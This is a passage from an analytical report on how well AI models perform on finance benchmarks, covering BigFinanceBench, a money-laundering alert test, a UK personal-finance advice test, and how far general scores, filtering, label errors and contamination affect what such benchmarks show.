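The agents can search the web and EDGAR, open pages and run Python code, and they have 50 steps per question. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, read the agent's answer and the record of what it did. The rubric score is the average share of points an agent earns, and answer accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. The table gives results, in percent, for six of the ten models.

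| Model | Rubric score | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 44.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3 | 6.6 |

These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones would probably do better on BigFinanceBench. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also scored about the same as each other on Finance Agent version 2, and the leader there is now almost 14 points ahead of both.

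On average, rubric scores are 16 points higher than answer accuracy, because an agent can do much of the work correctly and still give the wrong answer. The two measures usually rank models in the same order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on answer accuracy and trails it by 2.3 on the rubric. One possible reason is that Pro shows less of its working, since the judges can only give credit for steps they can see.

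The choice of judge changes answer accuracy by less than 1.3 points for every model, but it affects rubric scores more. GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points higher on the rubric with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge than with Gemini, which moved it from third place to first. Claude scored its own work only 1.9 points higher than Gemini scored it.

### A wrong rate and a wrong cost

One BigFinanceBench question is about Udemy, which sells online courses. In the third quarter of 2025, its business division had annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) of $527.20 million. The agent must project this figure a year ahead, assuming that new customers add $25 million and that the retention rate for all customers moves to the current rate for large ones. The retention rate is the share of last year's recurring revenue that existing customers still pay, after upgrades and cancellations.

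For large customers that rate is 97%, so the answer is

527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = $536.38 million,

an increase of $9.18 million, or 1.74%.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered this correctly and earned all 32 points. Two attempts to open Udemy's own pages failed, so it worked its way through the regulator's file listings to the original press release. An early search result had already shown two retention rates side by side, 97% for large customers and 93% for all customers. An agent that used the second would calculate

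527.20 × 0.93 + 25 = $515.30 million,

a fall of 2.26%. The company would appear to be shrinking, with nothing in the arithmetic to warn the reader.

That agent would also lose at least 26 of the 32 points. Only three of those 26 are for finding the right rate. The other 23 are for the calculations that follow, even though the agent would have done them correctly with the rate it had.

A second question is whether the adjusted EBIT of Dayforce, which makes software for managing staff, is too high for someone who considers capitalised software a real cost. Adjusted EBIT is management's own version of profit before interest and tax. A company that capitalises software records the development spending as an asset instead of an immediate expense, then charges it against profit over several years, which is called amortisation.

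For 2024, management started from the official figure of $104.1 million and added back $156.6 million of share-based pay, $120.0 million of amortisation and $29.8 million of other items to reach $410.5 million. Dayforce also spent $90.1 million on capitalised software that year, none of which reduces the adjusted figure. The reference answer is therefore $410.5 million − $90.1 million = $320.4 million.

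There are several plausible ways to get a different result:

| Calculation | Result, $ million |
|---|---|
| Adjusted EBIT minus software spending (reference answer) | 410.5 − 90.1 = 320.4 |
| Adjusted EBIT minus amortisation of capitalised software | 410.5 − 70.7 = 339.8 |
| Adjusted EBIT minus all the amortisation added back | 410.5 − 120.0 = 290.5 |
| Official EBIT minus software spending | 104.1 − 90.1 = 14.0 |

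The last two are mistakes. Subtracting all the amortisation removes $49.3 million that the rubric does not attribute to capitalised software. The official figure already includes a charge for software, so subtracting the spending counts much of the cost twice. But $339.8 million is defensible, because the question refers to "capitalized software expense", and under accounting rules the expense for the year is the amortisation. An analyst who wants to know how much cash the company used would choose $90.1 million.

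Wang and colleagues meant to exclude questions on which experts could reasonably disagree. They told authors to include a rubric step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would consider it necessary, but they didn't test whether the steps met this standard. The Dayforce question says "last year", although the rules required a fixed date. In the loan question, experts could disagree about how to calculate debt and EBITDA, but the agreement defines both, so an agent that opens it can find the required definitions.

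### Where the work goes wrong

BigFinanceBench sorts its criteria into three main stages: retrieval (finding a figure), definition (stating a formula or method) and calculation, which accounts for 63% of the points. As the Udemy example shows, a single wrong input can make an agent lose most of its calculation points, so calculation may not be the models' weakest stage, even though it first appears to be.

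The researchers therefore looked separately at runs that had full marks for retrieval and definition. In those runs, nine of the ten models earned between 84.1% and 87.6% of the calculation points. The tenth, GPT-5.4 Mini, did worse and had few such runs. The nine models differed much more in how many of these runs they had. On the same set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 444 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 181. The better agents do better mainly because they collect the right inputs more often.

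Arithmetic may look easier in this comparison than it is, because agents are more likely to find every input when the question is simple. Comparing models only on the same questions partly corrects for this, and the nine models still score within about five points of one another. The division into stages is also rough, because software assigned each criterion to a stage by its leading verb. "Adjusts" counts as calculation, for example, although deciding what to adjust is an accounting decision. Some of the 12% to 16% of calculation points that agents lose after finding every input may therefore also come from wrong choices, especially since Python can do the arithmetic.

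The better models also scored six to nine points lower on questions that use 8-K filings than on questions that use annual reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because 8-Ks, which companies submit after events such as a results announcement, have a less standard layout.

Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used up their 50 steps without submitting an answer in about a third of runs. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, ended 83% of its runs by writing text instead of using the tool for submitting an answer. The paper describes these as answers from memory, but Gemma still earned 34.7% of the points, which would be hard without looking anything up. Some of its runs may have included proper research and only failed to use the submission tool, in which case the problem is partly in the harness.

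Using several models would help a little. The top three are almost tied overall, but each does best on about a third of the questions. Choosing a model according to the type of task and source would raise the rubric score by 4.5 points, to about 63%. Even picking the best of all ten models for every question, which is possible only after the answers are marked, would raise it only to 72%.

### What is left for the reviewer

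The best all-pass score on Finance Agent version 2 is 55.79%, so about 44 of every 100 answers need correction, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

The two scores together suggest how serious the faults are. If one model achieved both the best all-pass score and the best partial credit, 56 of every 100 answers are perfect and earn 56 of its 65 points. The other 44 earn fewer than ten points in total, or about 22% of full credit each on average. If an answer that passes its dealbreakers but misses something else earns 70% on average, only about 14 of the 44 pass their dealbreakers. The remaining 30 score zero, usually because an essential fact or number is wrong. A reviewer could finish the 14 quickly but might have to redo the 30.

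Whether the agent saves time depends on how long checking takes. Experts needed 16.8 minutes on average to answer a question in the first version of Finance Agent, so 100 questions would take them 28 hours. Suppose a reviewer spends c minutes checking each of the agent's answers and redoes the 44 faulty ones from scratch. The total in minutes is

100c + 44 × 16.8 = 100c + 739,

which is less than the expert's 1,680 minutes only if c is below 9.4. In general, checking has to take less than the all-pass share of the time needed to do the work, here 56%. At five minutes per check the reviewer saves about seven hours, and at 12 minutes the agent makes the job longer. The questions in version 2 are harder and would take an expert more than 16.8 minutes, but checking them would take longer too.

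Reviewers also miss errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty answers still approves four or five of them. That reviewer approves about 60 answers in total, so roughly 7% of the approved work is wrong.

The model's fee matters less than the reviewer's time. Gemini 4 Argon costs $4.38 per question, the price of about three minutes of expert time at the $91.40 an hour that Bigeard and colleagues used. But the most accurate model isn't always the best value. According to Vals AI, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4.83 per question on version 2.1, while Meta's Muse Ember scores 63.83% for $0.06. Ember therefore saves $477 over 100 questions. If its lower score means about six more answers to redo, the saving covers almost an hour of expert time for each. Ember is then cheaper for a firm that checks every answer, but a single missed error may cost a firm far more than $477.

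Even an answer that passes may need correcting. In one of Vals AI's examples from version 1.1, the model had to work out how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. It correctly answered that the number fell by 78.72%, from 5,477,608 to 1,165,827, and got full marks. It added that the fall was largely due to a higher share price. But the monthly figures in its answer show that Netflix's spending on buybacks fell from about $2.5 billion to $0.9 billion. If spending had stayed the same, the higher price would have reduced the number of shares by only about 42%. A client would have read the model's explanation, but it didn't affect the mark because the question was only about the size of the change.

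BigFinanceBench suggests that a reviewer should first check the source, period and definition behind each input. For Udemy, the reviewer has to read one press release and notice which of two retention rates the question is about. Dayforce takes longer, because the rubric requires a search through other filings to find how much of the $120.0 million of amortisation relates to software. An agent that links to the right page saves the reviewer that search. The first version of Finance Agent asked models to list their sources, but Bigeard and colleagues didn't check whether the sources supported the answers.

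## Decisions on incomplete evidence: money-laundering alerts and personal finance questions

An analyst can settle a dispute about a debt ratio by reading the loan agreement, but some financial work requires decisions that no document can settle and that someone may have to defend months later. L1 AML Bench tests models on one such task, reviewing money-laundering alerts. A British test by the software company Saturn covers another, answering people's questions about pensions, tax and debt.

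### What a first-line analyst does

Banks use software that raises an alert when it detects a suspicious pattern of payments. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400, $9,700 and $9,200 in cash within eight days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime. These deposits may be an attempt to do that, or they may be the café's takings from a good week.

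A first-line analyst compares the deposits with the café's usual takings, reviews its counterparties (the people and companies it pays or is paid by), and checks the owner's name against sanctions lists and news reports. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may recommend reporting the customer to the authorities. Most of the work is routine. Bretton AI, the company behind L1 AML Bench, says first-line alerts took up most of one customer's staff time, and each escalation pulled a senior analyst away from other work.

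The analyst also records the facts and the reasons for the decision. For the café, the analyst might note that cash deposits rose just as much during last year's street festival. Supervisors can ask to see such records, and without them they can't tell whether the analyst decided carefully or guessed correctly. The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, for example, can inspect the firms it supervises directly and request their data, according to Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026).

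### Right decisions, weak records

L1 AML Bench, released in December 2026, tests 14 models on 79 cases. To pass a case, a model must make the right escalation decision and write an accurate, defensible record. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon passed 43% of cases, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%, GPT-6 Astra with 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 33%.

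Across all the models, 65% of attempts reached the same decision as the human analysts, but only 28% also met the standard for the record. The other 37% had an inadequate record, so more than half of the matching decisions would have needed further work before a bank could rely on them.

Even the 65% overstates performance, because a coin toss would match the analysts 50% of the time if half the cases call for escalation. With the same correction for guessing as on the CFA exams, 65% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 30% of cases. *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier test. Cove Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and the best model got one in three risk ratings wrong.

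The average pass rate on L1 AML Bench fell to 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties. Part of that drop could come from compounding errors, because each counterparty gives a model another chance to make a mistake.

But errors of judgement, rather than missing or misread data, were the main reason for wrong decisions. They accounted for at least 70% of wrong decisions for 11 of the 14 models. A model might correctly list the café's three deposits, the $10,000 threshold and last year's takings, then wrongly conclude that a good week explains the deposits. On BigFinanceBench, by contrast, agents did most of the calculations correctly once they had the right inputs. Better search would therefore help more there than it would with a model that already has the facts but misjudges them.

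Eight of the models erred more often by closing an alert that needed escalation than by escalating harmless activity. A needless escalation takes up some of a senior analyst's time, while a missed one can let a criminal keep using the account and expose the bank to a penalty. Accuracy counts both errors equally. If 50 of 1,000 alerts need escalation, a model that closes every alert is 95% accurate but misses all 50.

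That model would also reduce escalations to zero, so a fall in escalations is not evidence of good decisions either. Bretton AI advertises that its software cut one customer's escalations by about 95%. The customer would have to recheck a sample of the closed alerts to know whether this was an improvement.

### A small test from an interested company

With 79 cases, a score of 43% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Only about eight cases separate first place from fifth, so the order of the leaders could easily change with a different set of cases. The overall finding is more secure, since even the top of that range is 54%.

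Every model failed 24 of the cases, so even choosing the best model for each case would give a score of at most 70%. Some of the 24 may be hard, while others may have a questionable reference decision or too strict a standard for the record. Other analysts could check this with little effort by reviewing just those 24. If all of them were faulty and Bretton removed them, Gemini 4 Argon's score would rise to about 62%.

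Bretton has a commercial interest in the result. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* offers banks AI-run casework at half the price per case. In February, Bretton AI (2026) wrote that AI workflows excel at first-line alert reviews. The benchmark tests general models rather than Bretton's product, so this claim and the low scores could both be true. Together they suggest that a bank should buy specialised software instead of using a general model directly. However, Bretton would gain little from making AI look bad at the work it sells, and a bank can test both options on its own closed alerts.

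### 121 questions about money

Saturn's test, published in September 2026, concerns people who ask a chatbot for advice instead of paying an adviser. About 382,000 UK adults without an adviser have used AI to help with decisions about £47.4 billion, according to Professional Adviser's *AI becomes one of UK's leading 'advisers' with £47.4bn under influence* (2026). That averages about £124,000 each.

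Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) describes how the company's own specialists tested 18 models with 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn ran each question five times on each model, for a total of 10,890 answers, and set specific criteria for each question. An answer failed if it contained a factual error, missed a key point or left out an important warning, according to the company's announcement, printed in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.

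This is all-pass scoring. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives more of the results. The averages leave out one retired model.

| | Answers that failed, % |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57 |
| Paid models | 49 |
| Free models | 63 |
| Easy questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46 |
| Hard questions (several parts, interacting tax rules, exact figures) | 88 |
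| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39 |
| Best model, hard questions only | 67 |
| Worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 |

One of Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes, about pension tax rules, could have left a saver with a £17,500 tax charge. In another case, models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first, which minimises interest and could be the right answer to a textbook question. But a person who is behind on rent and council tax has to pay those bills first, because falling behind on them can lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs.

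### Wrong or incomplete

Most of the failed answers were incomplete. Of all failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. If each failed answer belongs to only one category, about 32 of every 100 answers failed because they were incomplete. Counting those as passes would lower the failure rate from 57% to about 25%.

That would be too generous, since a saver who isn't told about a deadline can lose as much as one who is told the wrong date. But not all of the 57% of answers that failed contained something false. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3%, or about 1.3% of all answers.

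The results for easy questions also suggest that the strict standard strongly affects the scores. Models that can pass all three levels of the CFA exam are unlikely to lack the knowledge for nearly half of a set of basic questions. As on Fin-RATE, an otherwise correct answer fails if it omits one required point. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did very well on GPQA Diamond, failed 73% of Saturn's tests, the second-worst result. It may have given shorter answers, or it may know less about British rules.

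Question-by-question results from the five runs could also show how dependable the models are. Claude Opus 5's 61% average could come from passing the same questions every time or different ones on each run.

The failures are hard for users to spot because the wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, asked AI companies to attach clear disclaimers to their tools' guidance about money. A disclaimer on every answer may persuade some people to see an adviser, but it doesn't help them spot an invented rule.

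Saturn also stands to gain from low scores for general chatbots. More than 750 advice firms use its software, and its chief executive wants the regulator to cover AI advice, which could restrict the free chatbots that compete with those firms. *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reported that in July the company was promoting a new AI system meant to make smaller clients worth serving, which such scores help to sell. Saturn's staff also wrote the criteria, and adding one more required warning to each question would have raised the failure rate.

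Research that judges advice by its likely effect is more favorable. An answer that fails Saturn's test because it omits an allowance could still leave a person better off than no advice. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes findings that AI advice encourages people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they age, but often fails to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, prompts written by women or by people with less financial knowledge led to recommendations that would build less wealth.

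### What a second expert would have said

Both tests treat an expert's view as the correct answer, but experts disagree. When five journalists at the personal finance publication Money graded AI answers to 25 questions, their marks sometimes differed by two letter grades. The journalists were not financial advisers and had no detailed criteria, so advisers using Saturn's criteria would probably agree more often. Randall's articles on L1 AML Bench and the Saturn test don't report how often experts agree.

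For money-laundering decisions, it's possible to estimate how much disagreement would matter. Suppose an analyst makes the right choice between closing and escalating with probability a, and a model does so with probability t. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so

match rate = ta + (1 − t)(1 − a).

The table shows what a match rate of 65% would mean at different levels of analyst accuracy.

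| Analyst's accuracy | How often two analysts agree | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 80% | 68% | 75% |

If analysts are right 90% of the time, the models' accuracy is only about four points higher than the 65% figure. If analysts are right 80% of the time, two analysts agree with each other only slightly more often than a model agrees with them, and the model is nearly as accurate as they are. The 65% figure fits both cases, but a bank would draw very different conclusions from them. The models could also be less accurate than the table suggests if they make the same mistakes as the analysts, for example by accepting the same plausible excuse from a customer.

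Saturn's questions are less ambiguous in one way, because many depend on written rules. For example, Claude told a graduate that they could stop repaying a student loan if they moved abroad. No such rule exists, and any competent adviser who looked it up would mark the answer wrong. Advisers are more likely to disagree about which warnings an answer must include. If a second adviser had an independent 95% chance of including each of six required points, they would fail about a quarter of the questions. Having a few advisers answer the same 121 questions without seeing the criteria would show how much of the 57% is due to the grading standard.

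People asking about their own money also leave out facts, much as RealFin removes a premise from exam questions. The right advice on a pension payment may depend on income that the person didn't mention. Advisers could either ask about it or explain the rule for each income band. Under all-pass scoring, a reply that only asks about income would fail unless the criteria allowed that response.

A money-laundering analyst can't always ask the customer, and two careful analysts may read the café's deposits differently. This is partly why banks keep written records, which let a supervisor check the facts and reasoning without having to agree with the decision. L1 AML Bench checks the record too, but a model that disagrees with the analysts fails however good its record is. Bretton could have several analysts decide each case separately and, when they disagree, accept either decision if the record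 supports it.

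## Whether general scores predict finance scores, and how far finance benchmarks can be trusted

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's general index and leads Finance Agent version 2.1 with 69.47%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the general index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but 27th on Finance Agent, with 60.75%. Claude Fable 5.2's results suggest that a buyer can rely on general scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra's suggest the opposite, so settling the question requires results from more models.

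### Twenty-five models on two tests

LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* republishes the general index. At the end of October 2026, it listed 25 of the 38 highest-scoring models on Finance Agent 2.1. Here are nine of them, with their ranks among the 25. Where a model has several reasoning settings, the index score is its highest score across those settings.

| Model | General index | Rank | Finance Agent 2.1, % | Rank |
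|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59.4 | 1 | 67.16 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 2 | 67.85 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 3 | 60.43 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.5 | 4 | 61.82 | 13 |
| Muse Wonder | 43.3 | 9 | 65.55 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.5 | 15 | 65.76 | 6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.7 | 21 | 63.32 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26.0 | 22 | 61.72 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 23.1 | 25 | 57.12 | 24 |

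A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For the 25 models, the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 1,120, which gives a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.57. With so few models, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.8. Adding Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Muse Ember (index score 36) barely changes the correlation, to 0.56.

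The model with the higher general score also has the higher finance score in 211 of the 297 pairs without a tie, or 71%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The general index is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but much less useful for choosing from it. Among the seven models with the highest index scores, the correlation between general and finance scores is slightly negative (−0.25), though seven models are too few to give this much weight. The top model on the index, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored only 0.7 points below the best model on the finance test, while the third, GPT-6 Astra, scored 7.4 points below it.

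Some of the disagreement is noise. If chance adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points to the finance scores, whose total standard deviation is 3.4, then about 81% of their variance is real. Correcting for this noise by dividing 0.57 by the square root of 0.81 raises the correlation to about 0.63. The 25 models also all come from the upper part of the finance table. Including weak models would probably raise the correlation, because nearly any test separates weak models from strong ones.

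OpenAI's models account for much of the rest. All three in the sample score roughly four to six points lower on Finance Agent than their general scores would suggest, and without them the correlation rises to about 0.7. On BigFinanceBench, however, GPT-5.5 had the most correct final answers of the six models shown earlier, and on LiveSearch GPT-6 Astra was about two points behind the leader, so the Finance Agent scores are weak evidence that OpenAI's models are bad at finance. The models may score lower on Finance Agent because they write shorter answers, which would hurt them on a rubric that rewards points a skilled analyst would add without being asked, or because they work less well with Vals AI's tools. A general score may therefore predict results on one finance test but not on another.

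### Why 29 points become six

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Muse Ember by 29 points on the general index but by less than six on Finance Agent 2.1. Scores across all 25 models are also closer together on the finance test. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, one of the measures Zhu and colleagues use to judge a benchmark, is about 30 points on the general index and nine on the finance test. Either the index overstates the differences between models or the finance test understates them.

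The way the benchmarks are scored explains part of this. Suppose a task has ten independent checks, and one model passes each check 90% of the time while another passes 95%. With partial credit, they score 90% and 95%, but if a task counts only when every check passes, they score about 35% and 60%. Finance Agent gives partial credit, though its dealbreakers move it toward all-or-nothing scoring. Much of the general index is closer to all-or-nothing. According to Artificial Analysis, a coding task in the index scores zero if it fails any blocking check, and the computer-terminal tests count only tasks that pass.

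The index also measures a lot that an analyst doesn't need, since coding and science each make up a quarter of it. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, shows that Mistral Large 4's overall score of 26.0 is the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Its weak coding and science scores put it 22nd of the 25 models overall, but it ranks 14th on finance. A buyer in finance would probably do better to compare only the knowledge-work scores.

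So the index overstates the differences that matter to an analyst, and partial credit understates them. A firm can't tell from either gap how much more correcting the weaker model's work will need.

The comparison also raises an objection to the idea that general benchmarks overstate accuracy in finance. Claude Fable 5.2's index score, 65, is lower than its finance score. The two scales aren't equivalent, but nobody would expect near-perfect work on filings from a score of 65. That's because only about a third of the index still comes from self-contained questions, and the rest comes from longer tasks such as office projects and software changes. The misleading impression comes from older tests of short questions, with scores in the nineties.

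### Whether science questions predict finance questions

*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to test those older benchmarks too. The researchers, from the company Lime FinTech, collected 3,993 short questions in eight sets. Some sets imitate the CFA exam and exams in technical analysis, some contain problems about trading and derivatives, and one comes from Russian-language olympiads. The researchers ran 31 models on these sets and on three public finance sets: FinQA, TAT-QA and ConvFinQA (a conversational version of FinQA).

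Vals AI has GPQA Diamond scores for 14 of these models in what appear to be the same versions. These are the rank correlations between the four sets of scores:

| | Public finance sets | Exam-style questions | Trading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Public finance sets | | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Exam-style questions | | | 0.86 |

The 0.53 depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which scored 73% on the questions modelled on CFA Level I, compared with 87% for the older GPT-5.2. Without GPT-5.4, the figure rises to 0.78.

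All six correlations are positive, as they would be if models differed mainly in one common ability. If every score reflected that ability plus something specific to the test, the correlation between two tests would be the product of each test's correlation with the ability. For example, two tests that each correlate with that ability at 0.87 would correlate with each other at 0.76. Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate a model's strength from how often it beats other models on all benchmarks except the one under study.

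GPQA Diamond contains no finance questions, yet it predicts the trading scores about as well as the public finance benchmarks do. With only 14 models, the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 is too small to be meaningful. A benchmark about finance is therefore not necessarily a better predictor of trading scores, and a bank comparing models on FinQA may learn little more than it would from physics questions.

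This holds for short questions. For long research tasks, the evidence is limited because Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond before most of the current models came out. Only five models clearly have scores on both GPQA Diamond and Finance Agent 2.1, and their rank correlation is 0.2. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scores higher than GLM 5.3 on GPQA Diamond (92.42% vs. 88.13%) but lower on Finance Agent (57.12% vs. 65.00%).

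Models can have particular weaknesses even when a strong common ability underlies their scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) divided a machine-learning textbook test into topics and compared the ranking of 12 models on each topic with their average ranking. The two rankings differed noticeably on many topics. Images also affect performance in ways that a score on text questions doesn't measure. *FinMR* (Deng, Peng et al., 2025) used 3,200 exam questions with charts, tables and diagrams, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did notably better on the mathematical questions when it saw the images directly.

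Even a perfect rank correlation between a science test and a finance test would not establish how accurate models are in finance, because every model could score 30 points lower on the finance test.

### What finance training adds

If general abilities carry over only partly to finance, a bank might prefer a model trained for finance. Fin-R1 is the best-documented example, and its results look contradictory. It had the best single-passage score on Fin-RATE, 57.48%, but scored 3.32% when it had to compare companies, and it got none of the tables in FinIndices right.

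The FINESSE-Bench results include three small finance-tuned models. The table compares them with Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, and with a much stronger general model. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Public finance sets | Exam-style questions | Trading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 85.7 | 56.5 | 52.1 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 85.4 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| Fino1-8B | 79.7 | 46.6 | 43.7 |
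| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 82.5 |

On the public sets, Fin-R1 scores about the same as Qwen3-8B and only five points below Claude Sonnet 4.6. On less familiar questions, it scores 12 to 15 points below Qwen3-8B and about 30 below Claude. The simplest explanation is that its training taught it to handle the kind of question found in the public sets, which gives a short passage or table and requires a calculation. If its training also included questions from those sets, its scores there partly reflect memorized answers.

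Mistral Small 3.2, a general model, shows the same pattern as the finance-tuned models, scoring 27 to 28 points lower on the other sets than on the public ones. Small models tend to have narrow abilities, and finance training didn't fix that. A fair test of the training would compare Fin-R1 with the model it started from rather than with Qwen3-8B, which may have had a better starting point.

Length is probably the main reason scores collapse on Fin-RATE, where a company comparison comes with over 50 times as much text as a single passage. Even modest lengths seem to lower scores. Questions modelled on CFA Level II average about 3,000 characters, compared with 350 for Level I. Between Level I and Level II, Fin-R1's score falls from 69.7% to 38.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 77.2% to 56.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's improves slightly. Level II is also harder in other ways, so length can't fully explain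 these drops.

Fin-R1's low accuracy on single values is enough to explain the zero on FinIndices tables. It got only 10.87% of single values right, even with the formula. If a table requires four independent indicators, a model with that accuracy would complete about one table in 7,000, and the test has only 157 tables.

Fin-R1 still has uses. Among the eight open models that Dai and colleagues checked, it was the best at noticing a missing premise in an English exam question. It seems well suited to short passages that other software has already selected, but a poor choice for tasks that require reading several filings.

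### Questions chosen because models fail

If finance benchmarks are unfairly hard, a low score may reflect the test more than the model. A common way to make a test hard is to drop the questions that models can already answer, as BigFinanceBench did.

Testing a model only on questions it has already failed can push its score far below its true accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 600 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 200 right, so its true accuracy is 70%. The testers run it once and keep only the questions it fails, which are about 100 of the uncertain ones and all 200 it never gets right. On this new 300-question test, the model gets about 50 right and scores about 17%.

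An equally good model whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would still score about 70% on those 300 questions. Filtering therefore lowers scores most for the models used as the filter, and next most for their close relatives. This can distort rankings, and it makes newer models look like a bigger advance than they are.

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If 30 of the original 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the model never matches them, all 30 questions stay in the final test, where their share rises from 3% to 10%.

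There are still good reasons to filter out easier questions. Islam and colleagues used language models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks, then kept only the hard ones because the easy and medium ones barely separated strong models from weak ones. The best of their 12 models scored 68% in corporate finance and 50% in personal finance, compared with 84% on BizBench, an older set of business and finance questions. All of these questions are short and about finance, but their difficulty affects scores as much as their subject does. A test of hard questions can therefore rank models well but give little information about how often they fail on ordinary requests.

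### Wrong answers in the answer key

General benchmarks also contain label errors. Audits cited by Islam and colleagues put the error rate at 6.5% for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 5% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But some general benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, have had more checking.

Finance question sets vary more. According to Stanishevskii and colleagues, the FinanceReasoning benchmark revised parts of existing sets of numerical finance questions. Stanishevskii and colleagues took their own questions from public websites and didn't fully record where each one came from. The gap between the audited and unaudited parts of FinIndices suggests that the error rate can be very high when software produces the answers and nobody checks them.

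Checking the textbook questions carefully took about 24 minutes each. An expert in each field solved a random sample without seeing the answers, then compared their answers with the given ones and read the reasoning. The finance expert, a doctoral student, found no errors in 80 corporate finance questions or in 22 on personal finance. But finding no errors in n questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, which is 4% for corporate finance and 14% for personal finance.

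In a second check, the expert reviewed questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. These are the most likely to be faulty, because when a reference answer is wrong, a strong model will often give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The expert found no errors in 47 corporate finance questions and one error in 26 personal finance questions, so nearly all the mistakes on these two tests were the models' own. The same check would take little work on other benchmarks, since it covers only the questions that the best models miss.

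It would be especially useful where scores have stopped rising well short of 100%. On FinQA, the 31 models tested by Stanishevskii and colleagues all scored between 71% and 83%, and small open models were not far behind the leaders. The financial professionals in the original study scored 91%. On CorpFin, which Vals AI has retired, the top three models all scored between 71% and 74%. This plateau could mean that the remaining questions are hard, or that some of their reference answers are wrong or a matter of opinion. If models from different companies give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is worth rechecking first.

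### Familiar questions and tidy ones

Contamination also makes models look better on finance benchmarks than they are. Islam and colleagues tested for it by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asking three leading models to guess it. Even a model that can work out the right answer shouldn't be able to reproduce the exact wrong option unless it has seen the question. The models guessed the hidden options much more often on two public finance sets, BizBench and xFinBench, than on newly written questions.

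That suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it. Wrong options in finance questions often come from typical mistakes, such as dividing by the closing balance instead of the average. A model that can reproduce these mistakes could calculate the hidden option without having seen it.

Memorisation also narrows the gaps between models. If a model remembers a share m of the answers and gets a share p of the rest right, it scores m + (1 − m)p. Suppose two models would get 80% and 60% right without memorisation, and both remember 30% of the answers. They then score 86% and 72%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. This may partly explain why Qwen3-8B scores almost as well on the public sets as a Qwen3 model with nearly 30 times as many parameters (85.1% against 86.7%) but trails it by 15 points on the exam-style questions.

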